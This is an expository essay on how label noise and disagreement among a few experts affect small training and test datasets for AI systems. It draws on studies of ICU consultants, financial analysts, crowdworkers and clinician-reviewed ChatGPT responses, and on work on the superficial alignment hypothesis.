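Thinking of the noise as coin flips also shows why the factor is squared. Replacing half of the labels with coin flips gives an error rate of 25%, since half the flips come out right anyway. A developer who knew which 500 of 1,000 labels were coin flips could discard them and keep 500 correct ones. Without that knowledge, the developer has to keep the flips, and the noise they add halves the effective size of the dataset again, to 250 correct labels.

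Angluin and Laird turned this reasoning into a guarantee. In the form given by Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a learner who chooses among N rules, one of them correct, will end up with a true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least

2 / (ε² (1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N / δ)

Suppose the customs official wants to be right about 80% of travellers, with 98% confidence that the training will achieve this, and has 100 rules to choose from. The formula requires about 720 labels if 10% are wrong, 1,840 if 25% are wrong and 11,500 if 40% are wrong. Diochnos notes that Laird later proved that fewer labels are enough, so the ratios between these figures are more informative than the figures.

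The official also needs an upper limit for η. Angluin and Laird showed how to find one from the noisy labels alone, by checking how closely the best rule can fit them. In Diochnos's version of the procedure, the first step requires 317 labels when the official has 100 rules. With a small dataset, having two experts label some of the same cases is simpler.

### From disagreement to effective sample size

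Two experts who err independently disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is D = 2η(1 − η). Expanding the square in the effective sample size gives

(1 − 2η)² = 1 − 4η(1 − η) = 1 − 2D

Under these assumptions, then, a developer can calculate the effective sample size directly from how often two experts disagree.

| Disagreement rate (D) | Error rate (η) | 1,000 labels are worth |
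|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 800 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 600 |
| 0.225 | 0.13 | 550 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 400 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The physicians who graded chatbot responses for HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If all of that disagreement came from independent mistakes on cases with a correct answer, 1,000 of their labels would be worth about 550 perfect ones. This figure is only illustrative, because some of the disagreement seemed to reflect stable differences between physicians.

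Even under the assumptions, 550 is approximate. It suits a choice between two imperfect rules, each of which gets some cases right that the other gets wrong, so some clean labels would favor each rule. If one rule is perfect, a single clean label can eliminate the other, while a noisy label only counts against it, so clean labels are worth more by comparison. In that case, 1,000 labels with D at 0.225 are worth only about 330 clean ones, judged by how quickly the chance of picking the imperfect rule falls as labels accumulate.

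The quantity 1 − 2D also equals kappa when experts use "yes" and "no" equally often, because chance agreement is then 0.5. When D is 0.20, 1 − 2D is 0.60, which matches kappa in the first of the earlier referral tables but not in the second, where referral was rare and kappa was 0.17. Multiplying the number of labels by kappa is therefore a reasonable shortcut only when the two answers are about equally common.

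### Why small datasets suffer more

Noise at a given rate has the effect of removing the same proportion of labels from a dataset of any size, but this adds more error when the dataset is small. With η at 0.25, noise roughly doubles the part of a system's error that comes from having too few labels. That part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so if it is 10 percentage points with 100 clean labels, it is 1 point with 10,000. Noise would then add about 10 points of error with the small dataset and about 1 point with the large one.

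A small dataset also has few examples of each type of case. Suppose each type, such as chest pain in a young adult or a fall in a patient on blood thinners, has one correct answer, and a simple learner assigns each type the majority label among its recorded examples. The table shows what happens to 1,000 labels when η is 0.25.

| Examples of each type | Number of types | Chance of a wrong majority | Types with the wrong answer |
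|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |
| 5 | 200 | 10% | 21 |
| 50 | 20 | about 0.01% | almost always 0 |

In every row, the dataset contains about 250 wrong labels, but they do much less harm when each type of case has many examples. Errors cancel only among cases that share an answer. If one expert wrongly refers a young adult with chest pain and another wrongly sends home a patient who fell, the overall referral rate is still correct, but the learner has two wrong labels.

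*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyses a similar learner, which estimates the probability of a "yes" for each type from the share of "yes" labels it has seen. If the true probability is γ, the expected squared error after n examples of a type is γ(1 − γ)/n. Without noise, one example would be enough, but with η at 0.25 the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 0.43 after one example, 0.19 after five and 0.06 after fifty.

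Real systems do better than these learners because they generalise between similar types, and pretraining already gives a language model some information about many of them. Experiments are needed to measure how much this protects a fine-tuned model against noise. It is unlikely to help much with a rare type whose correct answer differs from that of similar types, since one or two labels may be the only evidence for the exception.

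Label noise in a small test set can make a worse system score higher than a better one. Suppose one system is right on 85% of cases and another on 80%, and they give different answers on 15% of cases, with the first right on 10% and the second on the other 5%. If a quarter of the answer key is wrong, their expected scores are 67.5% and 65%, and even a perfect system's expected score is only 75%. With 200 test cases and a clean key, the worse system would score higher about 3% of the time, counting a tie as half. With the noisy key, this rises to 18%. Reducing it to 0.2% with the same rate of noise would take about 2,000 cases.

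Large datasets can tolerate far more noise. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained neural networks on images to which they had added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best network still recognised over 90% of clean test images. But reaching 90% took 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one (22,000 labels in total), and 10,000 correct labels when there were 50 (510,000 in total).

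These totals fit the inverse-square rule. The informative share of the labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, so the rule predicts the network would need about 21 times as many labels, and it needed about 23 times as many. The close match may be partly luck, since it rests on only two rounded figures. Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy on yes-or-no questions at any error rate below 0.5. Their proof applies only as the number of labels grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that accuracy for a developer with 500 labels.

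### Noise in hard cases

Experts make more mistakes on some cases than on others. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) uses a simple model in which all experts agree on easy cases and each labels hard cases at random, possibly favoring one label.

The formula n(1 − 2D) still holds on average after this change. Suppose that fair coin flips decide the labels for the hardest 45% of cases and that experts never err on the other 55%. Two experts disagree on half of the hard cases, so D is again 0.225, and 1,000 labels again include 550 good ones. But all 550 are on easy cases. The other 450 give no information about the correct answers to the hard cases, and collecting more like them would not help. *Label Noise* (2024) uses an example like this to prove a limit on what any learner can achieve. The limit holds because even a learner that has seen a case's noisy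 label can only guess at the correct one.

The ranking of systems is less secure. With evenly spread noise, the better system has the better expected score. A result in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) implies that with uneven noise, the score also depends on whether a system's mistakes fall on the noisy cases. Suppose a test set has 100 cases, of which 20 are hard and have coin-flip labels. System A gets every easy case right but is wrong on 10 hard ones, for a true error rate of 10%. System B gets every hard case right but is wrong on 6 easy ones, for a true error rate of 6%. Whatever they answer, each will disagree with about 10 of the hard-case labels, so their expected measured errors are 10% for A and 16% for B. A is expected to score better even though it is the worse system, and a larger test set would only produce this wrong ranking more reliably.

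Diochnos describes a version of uneven noise, called Massart noise, in which every case is still more likely to get the correct label than the wrong one. The correct rule then still has the lowest expected measured error, because on the cases where another rule differs from it, that other rule will on average disagree with more labels than it matches. With enough labels, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements will lead to the correct rule or one close to it, provided the correct rule is among the candidates. Measured error may still rank imperfect rules in the wrong order.

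Coin-flip labels on hard cases can also make a system get easy cases wrong. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov consider a learner that separates "yes" cases from "no" cases with a straight boundary, placed where it makes the fewest training errors. In their worst arrangement, a few easy "yes" cases lie just on the "yes" side of the true boundary, with a band of hard cases beyond them. If the hard cases by chance have more "no" labels than "yes" labels, and the surplus exceeds the number of those easy cases, the learner makes fewer training errors by moving its boundary to the far side of the band, but it then gets the easy cases wrong.

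The surplus grows only with the square root of the number of cases, so the share of easy cases at risk shrinks as the dataset grows. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov calculate that for 10,000 cases, 15% of them hard, a loss of about 1% of the easy cases cannot be ruled out with 95% confidence. The same scaling gives about 3% for 1,000 cases and 10% for 100, although their proof relies on approximations that are rough at that size. They conclude that such noise is "hazardous for small datasets" and less harmful to large ones.

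Some learners do not recover even with more data. The voted perceptron, which language researchers used widely at the time, moves its boundary every time it gets a training case wrong, and hard cases far from the boundary can keep pushing it in one direction. In a simplified model, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov show that its error rate on easy cases can stay constant however large the dataset is. The model again assumes a deliberately unfavourable arrangement of cases. A follow-up, *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (2010), reports quantitative evidence that hard-case noise occurs in a real dataset. Leaving out every disputed case removes only part of this noise, since two experts who each flip a fair coin will agree half the time.

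### Unequal error rates

Experts may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In the referral table where referral was rare, the clinicians disagreed on 20% of patients, which would imply an error rate of 11% if both kinds of mistake were equally likely. But if clinicians referred 11% of the patients who did not need it, mistakes would account for most of the table's 14% referral rate. More plausibly, they seldom refer a patient needlessly and more often miss one who should be referred.

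*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives each kind of mistake its own rate. The rate ρ₊ is the probability that a correct "yes" is recorded as "no", and ρ₋ is the probability that a correct "no" is recorded as "yes". The signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ instead of 1 − 2η. The labels are still informative as long as the two rates add to less than 1, so one of them can exceed 0.5.

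Suppose that clinicians miss 40% of the patients who need a referral and needlessly refer 10% of those who do not. The signal shrinks by a factor of 0.5, as it did with η at 0.25, so the number of labels needed again grows about fourfold. But the disagreement rate D is no longer an accurate measure of this loss. If half of the patients need a referral, two such clinicians disagree on 33% of patients. Using 1 − 2D, 1,000 of their labels would be worth 340 clean ones, whereas the squared signal factor gives 250.

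Unequal error rates also bias the learner. If a share q of a group of similar patients should see a specialist, and clinicians refer 60% of those who should and 10% of those who shouldn't, they will refer 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) of the group. This exceeds one half only if q is above 0.8. A learner that copies the majority label will therefore refer only groups in which over 80% of patients need a specialist, although the most accurate cutoff is 50%. More labels won't correct this bias, because they only make the learner's cutoff settle closer to 80%.

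Natarajan and colleagues prove that giving the two recorded labels different weights in training corrects the bias. In this example, an error on a recorded "refer" should count 0.65 and an error on a recorded "do not refer" 0.35, because a recorded "do not refer" is more likely to be a mistake. Calculating the weights requires knowing both error rates. They instead choose the weights by trial, keeping those that work best on labels held back from training, but a small dataset leaves few labels for that. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) finds that the intuition behind these corrections fails when each case has very many features, and that different weights can then do better than the theoretically unbiased ones.

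### Patterns in the disagreement

These calculations assume that experts' mistakes are independent given the case. In practice, an expert may repeat the same mistake, and a model trained on those labels can learn it.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated the difference. They generated 3,000 cases with known correct labels, using one feature with five values and five possible labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption.

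When the coder's mistakes were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low values of kappa. The network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because some correct answers were counted as wrong. When the coder overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels came from the same coder, so these copied mistakes counted as correct, and with enough overuse the network's measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy.

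The kappa at which scores became inflated depended on how strongly the feature predicted the correct label. When the relationship was very strong, scores were inflated only below a kappa of about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, they were inflated even between 0.67 and 0.8, a range researchers commonly accept. When it was weak, inflation could occur even above 0.8. Dataset size did not change the general pattern. The inverse-square rule does not help here because it describes how extra labels average out random mistakes, and repeated mistakes do not average out.

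Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns among the cases on which two experts disagree. If the disagreements are random, one expert's label for such a case should not help predict the other's. This test does not work with yes-or-no labels, because each expert's label is then always the opposite of the other's. A developer can instead count how many disagreements go in each direction. In the first referral table, the second clinician alone referred six patients and the first alone referred four, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the split had been ten to none, one clinician would almost certainly have been more inclined to refer.

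Both checks can miss patterns in a small sample, and neither can detect a mistake that both experts make. If two clinicians follow the same outdated guideline, D can be zero, and the formula then applies no discount to a set of 1,000 labels.

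## Whose judgment a small dataset passes on

Even where no label is correct, a model can learn how the experts who labelled its training data tend to judge. With few experts, it may mostly learn their personal standards. If a developer had hired only one of the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, the system would probably have learned that psychiatrist's standards, and the labels would not have shown how the other two would have judged.

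Developers usually want a system to reflect the judgment of a profession, not of whichever experts were available. How closely a few experts are likely to reflect the profession's judgment depends on how much experts differ and how the developer divides the work among them.

### More cases or more experts

Suppose that clinicians rate how urgently patients need a specialist, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a developer wants to estimate the average rating that the whole profession would give. The developer picks k experts at random, and each rates m different cases. The variance of the estimate is then

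variance = σ_b² / k + σ_w² / (k × m)

Here σ_b is level noise, the standard deviation between experts' average ratings, and σ_w is the standard deviation of one expert's ratings around that expert's average. The table shows results for 300 labels when σ_b is 0.3 points and σ_w is 0.8.

| Experts | Cases each | Variance between experts | Variance of single ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
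| 1 | 300 | 0.0900 | 0.0021 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0300 | 0.0021 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.0090 | 0.0021 | 0.11 |

The variance of single ratings depends only on the total number of labels, so it is the same in every row. The variance between experts shrinks only when more experts take part. If the lone expert rated 3,000 cases instead of 300, the standard error would fall only from 0.304 to 0.300, because the extra ratings give a more precise estimate of that expert's leaning but don't remove it.

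Survey statisticians express this kind of loss as an effective sample size, an approach that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits to Kish's 1965 work. The previous section compared labels with noise-free ones, but the comparison here is with labels that each come from a different expert. By that measure, 300 labels are worth about 66 if they come from ten experts, 23 if they come from three, and 8 if they come from one. However many cases one expert rates, the labels can never be worth more than (0.09 + 0.64) / 0.09, or about 8.

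Recruiting experts costs money too, so it rarely makes sense to hire 300 people for one case each. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the number of cases per expert is

m = √[(cost of recruiting an expert / cost of one label) × (σ_w² / σ_b²)]

Each expert should rate about 27 cases if recruiting an expert costs the same as 100 labels, and about 13 if it costs the same as 25. Many developers instead ask a few trusted specialists for hundreds of labels each.

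An expert may also lean strongly one way on one type of case but be typical on the rest. Suppose that 30 of the 300 cases concern dying patients and that experts' averages on those cases differ by 0.6 points. With three experts, the standard error for this group is 0.38 points, more than twice the standard error for the whole dataset. With ten experts, it is 0.24 points.

The formula assumes that no two experts rate the same case. If they all rate the same cases, the part of σ_w that comes from differences between cases averages out over m cases instead of k × m. Some overlap is still worthwhile, because without it a developer can't easily tell a strict expert from one who happened to receive mild cases.

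Reusing the same raters also makes test results look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two AI systems, one that reproduced human ratings and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. When they drew new raters for every conversation, a comparison of accuracy based on 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019, the estimated probability of a difference this large if the systems were equally good. When they kept the same raters throughout, as in a real dataset, the p-value was 0.045.

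Pandita and colleagues ran a simulation using online comments that people had rated in batches of 20. The smallest dataset that gave a significant difference in accuracy grew from 500 ratings to 2,500 when the simulation accounted for the batches. The raters were not specialists, and the fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried only a few dataset sizes.

### Eleven intensive-care consultants

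In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied how differences between experts' labels carried over into the models trained on them. They used 60 hourly records from the intensive care unit of a Glasgow hospital. Each record gave six variables: adrenaline dose, noradrenaline dose, concentration of oxygen supplied, blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate. Eleven of the unit's consultants had each independently rated all 60 records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable).

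The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, on each consultant's 60 ratings. They then ran the eleven models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. An A counted as correct for a patient who left alive and an E for one who died. The three middle ratings always counted as wrong.

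The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about patients who were discharged (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267). Sylolypavan and colleagues warn that the consultants gave few E ratings, which limits what can be concluded from the figure for deaths. The difference was in the same direction in a later test with other scoring rules, though that test used the same consultants and Bern database.

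The table gives results for seven of the eleven models. The researchers use "learnability" to mean how well a model predicts its own consultant's ratings on Glasgow records left out of its training.

| Consultant | Learnability | Discharges recognised (of 1,300) | Deaths recognised (of 1,300) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 1,064 | 239 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1,070 | 34 | 0.42 |
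| 6 | 0.60 | 375 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 900 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 970 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 556 | 354 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 156 | 320 | 0.18 |

A hospital using Consultant 4's model would see 82% of the patients about to leave rated A, compared with 12% if it used Consultant 10's. Some of this difference clearly comes from the consultants' habits. Consultant 2 rated 3% of the Glasgow records C and 10% E, and the resulting model rated 1% of the Bern patients C and 11% E. Consultant 8 rated 37% of the records C and 2% E, and the resulting model rated 13% of the patients C and 1.5% E. The models also relied on different variables. Whether a patient got an A depended most on the noradrenaline dose in Consultant 4's model and on the oxygen supplied in Consultant 2's.

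The experiment cannot show how much of the variation between models comes from lasting differences between consultants, because no consultant rated the same records twice. With only 60 examples, a few ratings that a consultant would have given differently on another day could noticeably change a model. The model trained on Consultant 8's ratings had only one example of E, the most severe category.

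### Votes and learnable experts

Sylolypavan and colleagues also trained a model on the majority rating of all eleven consultants. It was correct on 25.4% of the Bern records, below the average of about 30% for the individual consultants' models. A model trained on the majority rating of only consultants 2, 4 and 8, whose ratings were the most learnable, was correct on 43.8%. The researchers conclude that developers should check how learnable each expert's labels are and exclude poorly learnable labels before taking a majority vote.

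The results do not support this advice well. Learnability measures whether an expert applies a simple rule consistently, and a consistent rule can be wrong. A consultant who rated every patient A would be perfectly learnable. A model trained on those ratings would be correct on 50% of the Bern records, because half of those patients left alive. It would match the accuracy of the best consultant's model while missing every death.

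Consultant 2's model is fairly close to that rule. It gave an A to 71% of the Bern patients, or about 1,846 people. Only 1,064 of them were discharged, and the other 780 or so died within the hour. Doctors sometimes withdraw drugs from dying patients, which could make the patients' records resemble those of stable patients, but the study does not test this.

A vote could also do badly because it removes the extreme ratings that the test requires. If five consultants rate a patient A and six rate the same patient B, the majority rating is B, and a model trained on it has one fewer example of an A. This explanation can be checked against the follow-up test, which covered 1,064 Bern patients and used single decision trees instead of random forests. With the original scoring, the individual consultants' models recognised an average of 176 discharges and 78 deaths. The model trained on the full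 vote recognised only 71 discharges but 131 deaths. Two of the consultants' models also recognised 131 deaths, and only one recognised more. So the vote seems to have reduced the model's A ratings but not its E ratings, and to have made the model more severe instead of more moderate.

In the same test, the vote among the three learnable consultants correctly identified 287 discharges and 127 deaths, the same numbers as Consultant 2's model alone. The smaller vote's advantage over the full vote may therefore come more from Consultant 2's standard than from combining consistent experts.

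The researchers then tried a new scoring method. They averaged each model's ratings over a patient's last five hours, with A as 1 and E as 5, and treated an average of 3 or less as predicting discharge and 4 or more as predicting death. The full vote was now correct for 473 patients and the vote among learnable consultants for 480, practically a tie. Consultant 11's model did best, with 551 correct, although that consultant's ratings had been the least learnable, and the model of Consultant 8, the most learnable, did worst, with 452.

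Across the eleven consultants, the correlation between learnability and the outside score was 0.51 in the main test and −0.51 with the new scoring. With only eleven points, both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a relationship. The choice of voters was also fragile. Consultant 4's learnability of 0.70 corresponds to 42 of 60 ratings predicted correctly, and Consultant 10, who did not get a vote, had 39.

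No outcomes were available for the Glasgow patients, and the consultants had rated how ill each patient was, not whether the patient would be dead or discharged an hour later. An extremely unstable patient can still recover, so a consultant whose model scored badly in Bern may have judged severity well.

### Models that learn the annotator

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) had already found a related problem in much larger datasets of ordinary language. Their paper, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three collections of questions and sentences that paid online workers had written. In two of them, a few workers had written most of the examples. The researchers trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, and tested whether it learned individual writers' habits.

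Telling the model who wrote each example raised its accuracy on all three collections by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. The model could also often identify prolific writers from the text alone. It achieved an F1 score of 0.8 for the worker who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions. A score of 1 would mean that it found all of that worker's examples and attributed no one else's to them.

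Geva and colleagues then tested the model on workers whose examples it had never seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size, for all five groups of workers tested. To check whether these workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers held out the most prolific workers one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of each worker's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the worker's style. On the largest dataset, with over 400,000 examples, the same change made little difference.

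These workers wrote text for tasks with an agreed answer, and BERT is far weaker than current models. The closest equivalent in an expert dataset is a set of reference answers written by a few lawyers or physicians, where phrasing, length and favourite arguments can all identify the author. Experts who only tick a box leave fewer such clues to their identity.

Geva and colleagues recommend that the training and test examples come from different people. A random split puts every expert's cases in both sets, so a system can score well by imitating the experts it trained on. With three experts, a developer can train on two, test on the third, and repeat this until each has been left out once. In a contested domain, though, a low score on the third expert's cases may mean either that the system learned irrelevant habits from the other two or that the third expert legitimately disagrees with them.

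### One analyst as the answer key

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly one competent financial analyst can score against another. The researchers collected valuation models, the spreadsheets in which analysts forecast a company's finances and calculate what its shares are worth. They found 65 companies with two or three independently built models, 137 models in all. They treated one analyst's model as the answer key and graded another's model of the same company against it.

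The grading covered up to nine quantities, each with a tolerance. Revenue forecasts had to be within 5% of the key, for example, and share values within 10%. Among the 108 comparisons with at least three quantities to grade, the median score was 0.33, so a typical professional matched the key on a third of the quantities. At a pass mark of 0.70, 92.6% of the comparisons would fail, and a third would still fail if every tolerance were four times as wide.

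| Quantity | Comparisons within tolerance |
|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% |
| Equity risk premium | 42% |
| Tax rate | 32% |
| Beta | 27% |
| Long-run growth rate | 27% |
| Share value | 24% |
| Cost of capital | 13% |

The risk-free rate is the return on a safe investment, such as a government bond, and analysts can largely look it up. The cost of capital is the annual rate at which they discount the company's future cash flows, and it requires much more judgment. The median difference between two analysts' figures for it was 1.47 percentage points. If a company's cash flow will grow by 2% a year forever, its value is proportional to 1 / (cost of capital − 2%), so raising the cost of capital from 8% to 9.47% lowers the value by about 20%.

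Lu and colleagues interpret the ranking in the table as evidence that professionals disagree more about quantities that depend less on public information and more on judgment. This is probably broadly true, but some of the pattern is arithmetic. Analysts calculate the cost of capital from several other quantities in the table, so differences in those accumulate in it. The tolerances also vary in strictness, and the tax rate ranks low even though a good deal of public information about it is available. There are also fewer comparisons than there seem to be, because each pair of models is graded in both directions. The 13% corresponds to about 8 of 61 pairs.

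The models also differed in date, purpose and quality, so the scores reflect more than disagreement between equally informed analysts. The median score remained 0.33 when Lu and colleagues compared only models built from the same year's accounts, so different dates do not explain the result. All the models came from one commercial provider, whose analysts may not be typical.

Some analysts were better than others, even though agreement was low. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues asked 55 people to build models and graded them without relying on a single analyst's answers. For example, they accepted a range of values for the cost of capital, based on professional practice. Senior analysts passed 88.9% of the criteria that required judgment, junior analysts 59.1% and finance students 45.2%. An AI judge graded many of these criteria. The same provider supplied both the participants and the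 models behind the accepted ranges, so the test may partly reward that network's conventions.

A developer who improves a system's score against a single answer key moves the system towards one person's opinions. Training on two analysts' labels and testing on a third's would do little to prevent this unless the grading also allowed for reasonable differences between the analysts.

### Recruiters and guideline writers

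The people who recruit experts also influence what a system learns, even if they never label a case. They choose where to look for experts, whereas the variance formula assumes that experts are a random sample of their profession. Suppose that labeling habits vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, in addition to the 0.3 between individual experts. Ten experts from one hospital, with 30 cases each, then give a standard error of 0.23 points. Three experts from three hospitals, with 100 cases each, give 0.21. The effect of using a single hospital outweighs the benefit of seven more experts, and measuring agreement among the ten would not reveal this. All eleven consultants in the Glasgow study worked at the same hospital.

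The people who write the labelling guidelines influence a dataset differently, through the examples they choose. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language datasets for which online workers had written questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of the instruction examples shared one pattern of wording, and about 61% of the workers' questions followed it. In one dataset, about identifying who or what a text refers to, 36% of the instruction examples asked for a name in much the same words, and so did almost 60% of the workers' questions.

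For two of the datasets, the researchers also collected questions without showing any examples, and the pattern became much less common. This is good evidence that the examples caused the pattern. Models trained on the full datasets scored about 7% higher on questions that followed the pattern than on the rest, though the gap was only about 3% for larger models. Experts might resist such cues better than online workers, but they have less freedom when the guidelines define a good answer.

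Guidelines often change after labelling begins. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports interviews about data for self-driving cars. One practitioner said that clients supply guidelines but the labelling firm frequently revises them. Another recalled guidelines that never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so labellers interpreted the word differently. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a system that finds objects in images, describes a spreadsheet where researchers answered the labelling firm's questions about ambiguous cases. The researchers also regularly added new cases to the guidelines. Each answer sets a standard for later labels, though the researcher who gave it does not appear in the data as a labeller.

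OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how recruitment, guidelines and expert judgment can combine. It describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped the company change how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance on AI. Each did one or more of four things: write ideal responses, analyse the model's responses, rate their safety, or give general advice. The figure of 170 therefore does not mean that 170 people judged any particular response or rule.

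OpenAI wrote the guides that define ideal and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and outside experts reviewed them. It also chose to begin with psychosis and mania, and says the clinicians it consulted validated its areas of focus. Such a review can catch clinical mistakes, and written definitions reduce disagreement caused by vague instructions. But the reviewers started from the company's draft. Clinicians writing their own definitions might have drawn the line between healthy and unhealthy reliance on a chatbot differently.

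OpenAI published two kinds of results on difficult conversations. Clinicians compared over 1,800 responses from a new version of GPT-5 and from older models, and an automated test measured how often responses complied with the company's taxonomies.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Non-compliant responses, automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 39% | 73% to 8% (a fall of 89%) |
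| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 23% to 9% (a fall of 61%) |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 3% (a fall of 94%) |

The improvement is larger in every row when the company's definitions are the standard. Some of the difference may come from the baselines, because the clinicians' figures are relative to GPT-4o and the automated figures are relative to an earlier version of GPT-5. The conversations may also have differed. Still, a system trained towards a set of definitions will tend to look best when graded by those definitions.

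The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls "fair inter-rater reliability". OpenAI gives no figure corrected for chance, such as kappa. If half of the responses were undesirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If only a fifth were, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

The announcement also does not explain how OpenAI handled the 23% to 29% of judgments on which clinicians differed. If a developer needs one label for every response, a person or a rule has to settle these disagreements. If two clinicians judged each response and one colleague broke the ties, that colleague alone would decide about a quarter of the labels, including most of those near the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A fixed rule would have the same influence. Lu and colleagues had their AI judge grade each criterion five times and resolved ties in favour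 of the lower grade, which makes the standard slightly stricter wherever the votes are evenly split.

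## How language models respond to disagreement in small training sets

In the Glasgow study, each intensive-care model learned everything it knew about patients from one consultant's 60 ratings. A language model has already picked up a good deal of medicine, law and economics from its pretraining text, so it may depend less on the few experts who label its fine-tuning data. The argument that it still depends on them heavily runs in four steps:

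1. About a thousand examples can set how a language model behaves in a field.
2. Different experts would write or label those examples differently.
3. The model carries these differences over to new cases.
4. So the choice of a few experts has large effects on the system.

There is good evidence that experts differ. The three psychiatrists scored the same chatbot responses very differently, and professional analysts rarely agreed on what a company was worth. A model can adopt only the stable part of such differences, because occasion noise follows no standard that it could learn. The evidence is more mixed on how much a model learns from a thousand examples and on whether experts' differences carry over to new cases.

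### How much a thousand examples teach

LIMA, which fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, mostly measured whether people liked the answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured whether the answers were right. They fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy closely followed a power law:

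P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so the law gives no reason to stop at a thousand examples.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a single task. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 46.5% for the version trained on worked solutions. On multi-step questions, the figures were 21% and 36%. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's answers to the mathematics problems better in 84.4% of cases and the other version's better in only 0.24%. Among the wrong answers, formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall.

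A model trained on a thousand legal memos might similarly sound like a lawyer well before it reasons like one. Contested domains have no answer key, so this gap is harder to detect there than in mathematics.

Raghavendra and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their results still fit the claim that a thousand examples can set a model's behaviour, since replacing one thousand examples with another thousand tripled the model's accuracy in mathematics.

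Later work has narrowed the dispute. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports tests that gave base models only the shallow part of what alignment changes. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but a gap remained in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that both sides have used vague terms. It restates the hypothesis in terms of the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform a task well. After post-training, two models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, needed much shorter programs to reach the same strong performance. On this view, further training can make an ability far easier to use without creating it.

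A small dataset therefore seems able to set a model's style and general stance, but not to teach it most of a difficult skill. Deciding whether to refer patients at a 10% or 20% risk is probably closer to a stance than a skill, because pretraining text includes both cautious and relaxed advice. If so, a few hundred examples might be enough to move a model from one threshold to the other.

### Pretraining as protection against stray labels

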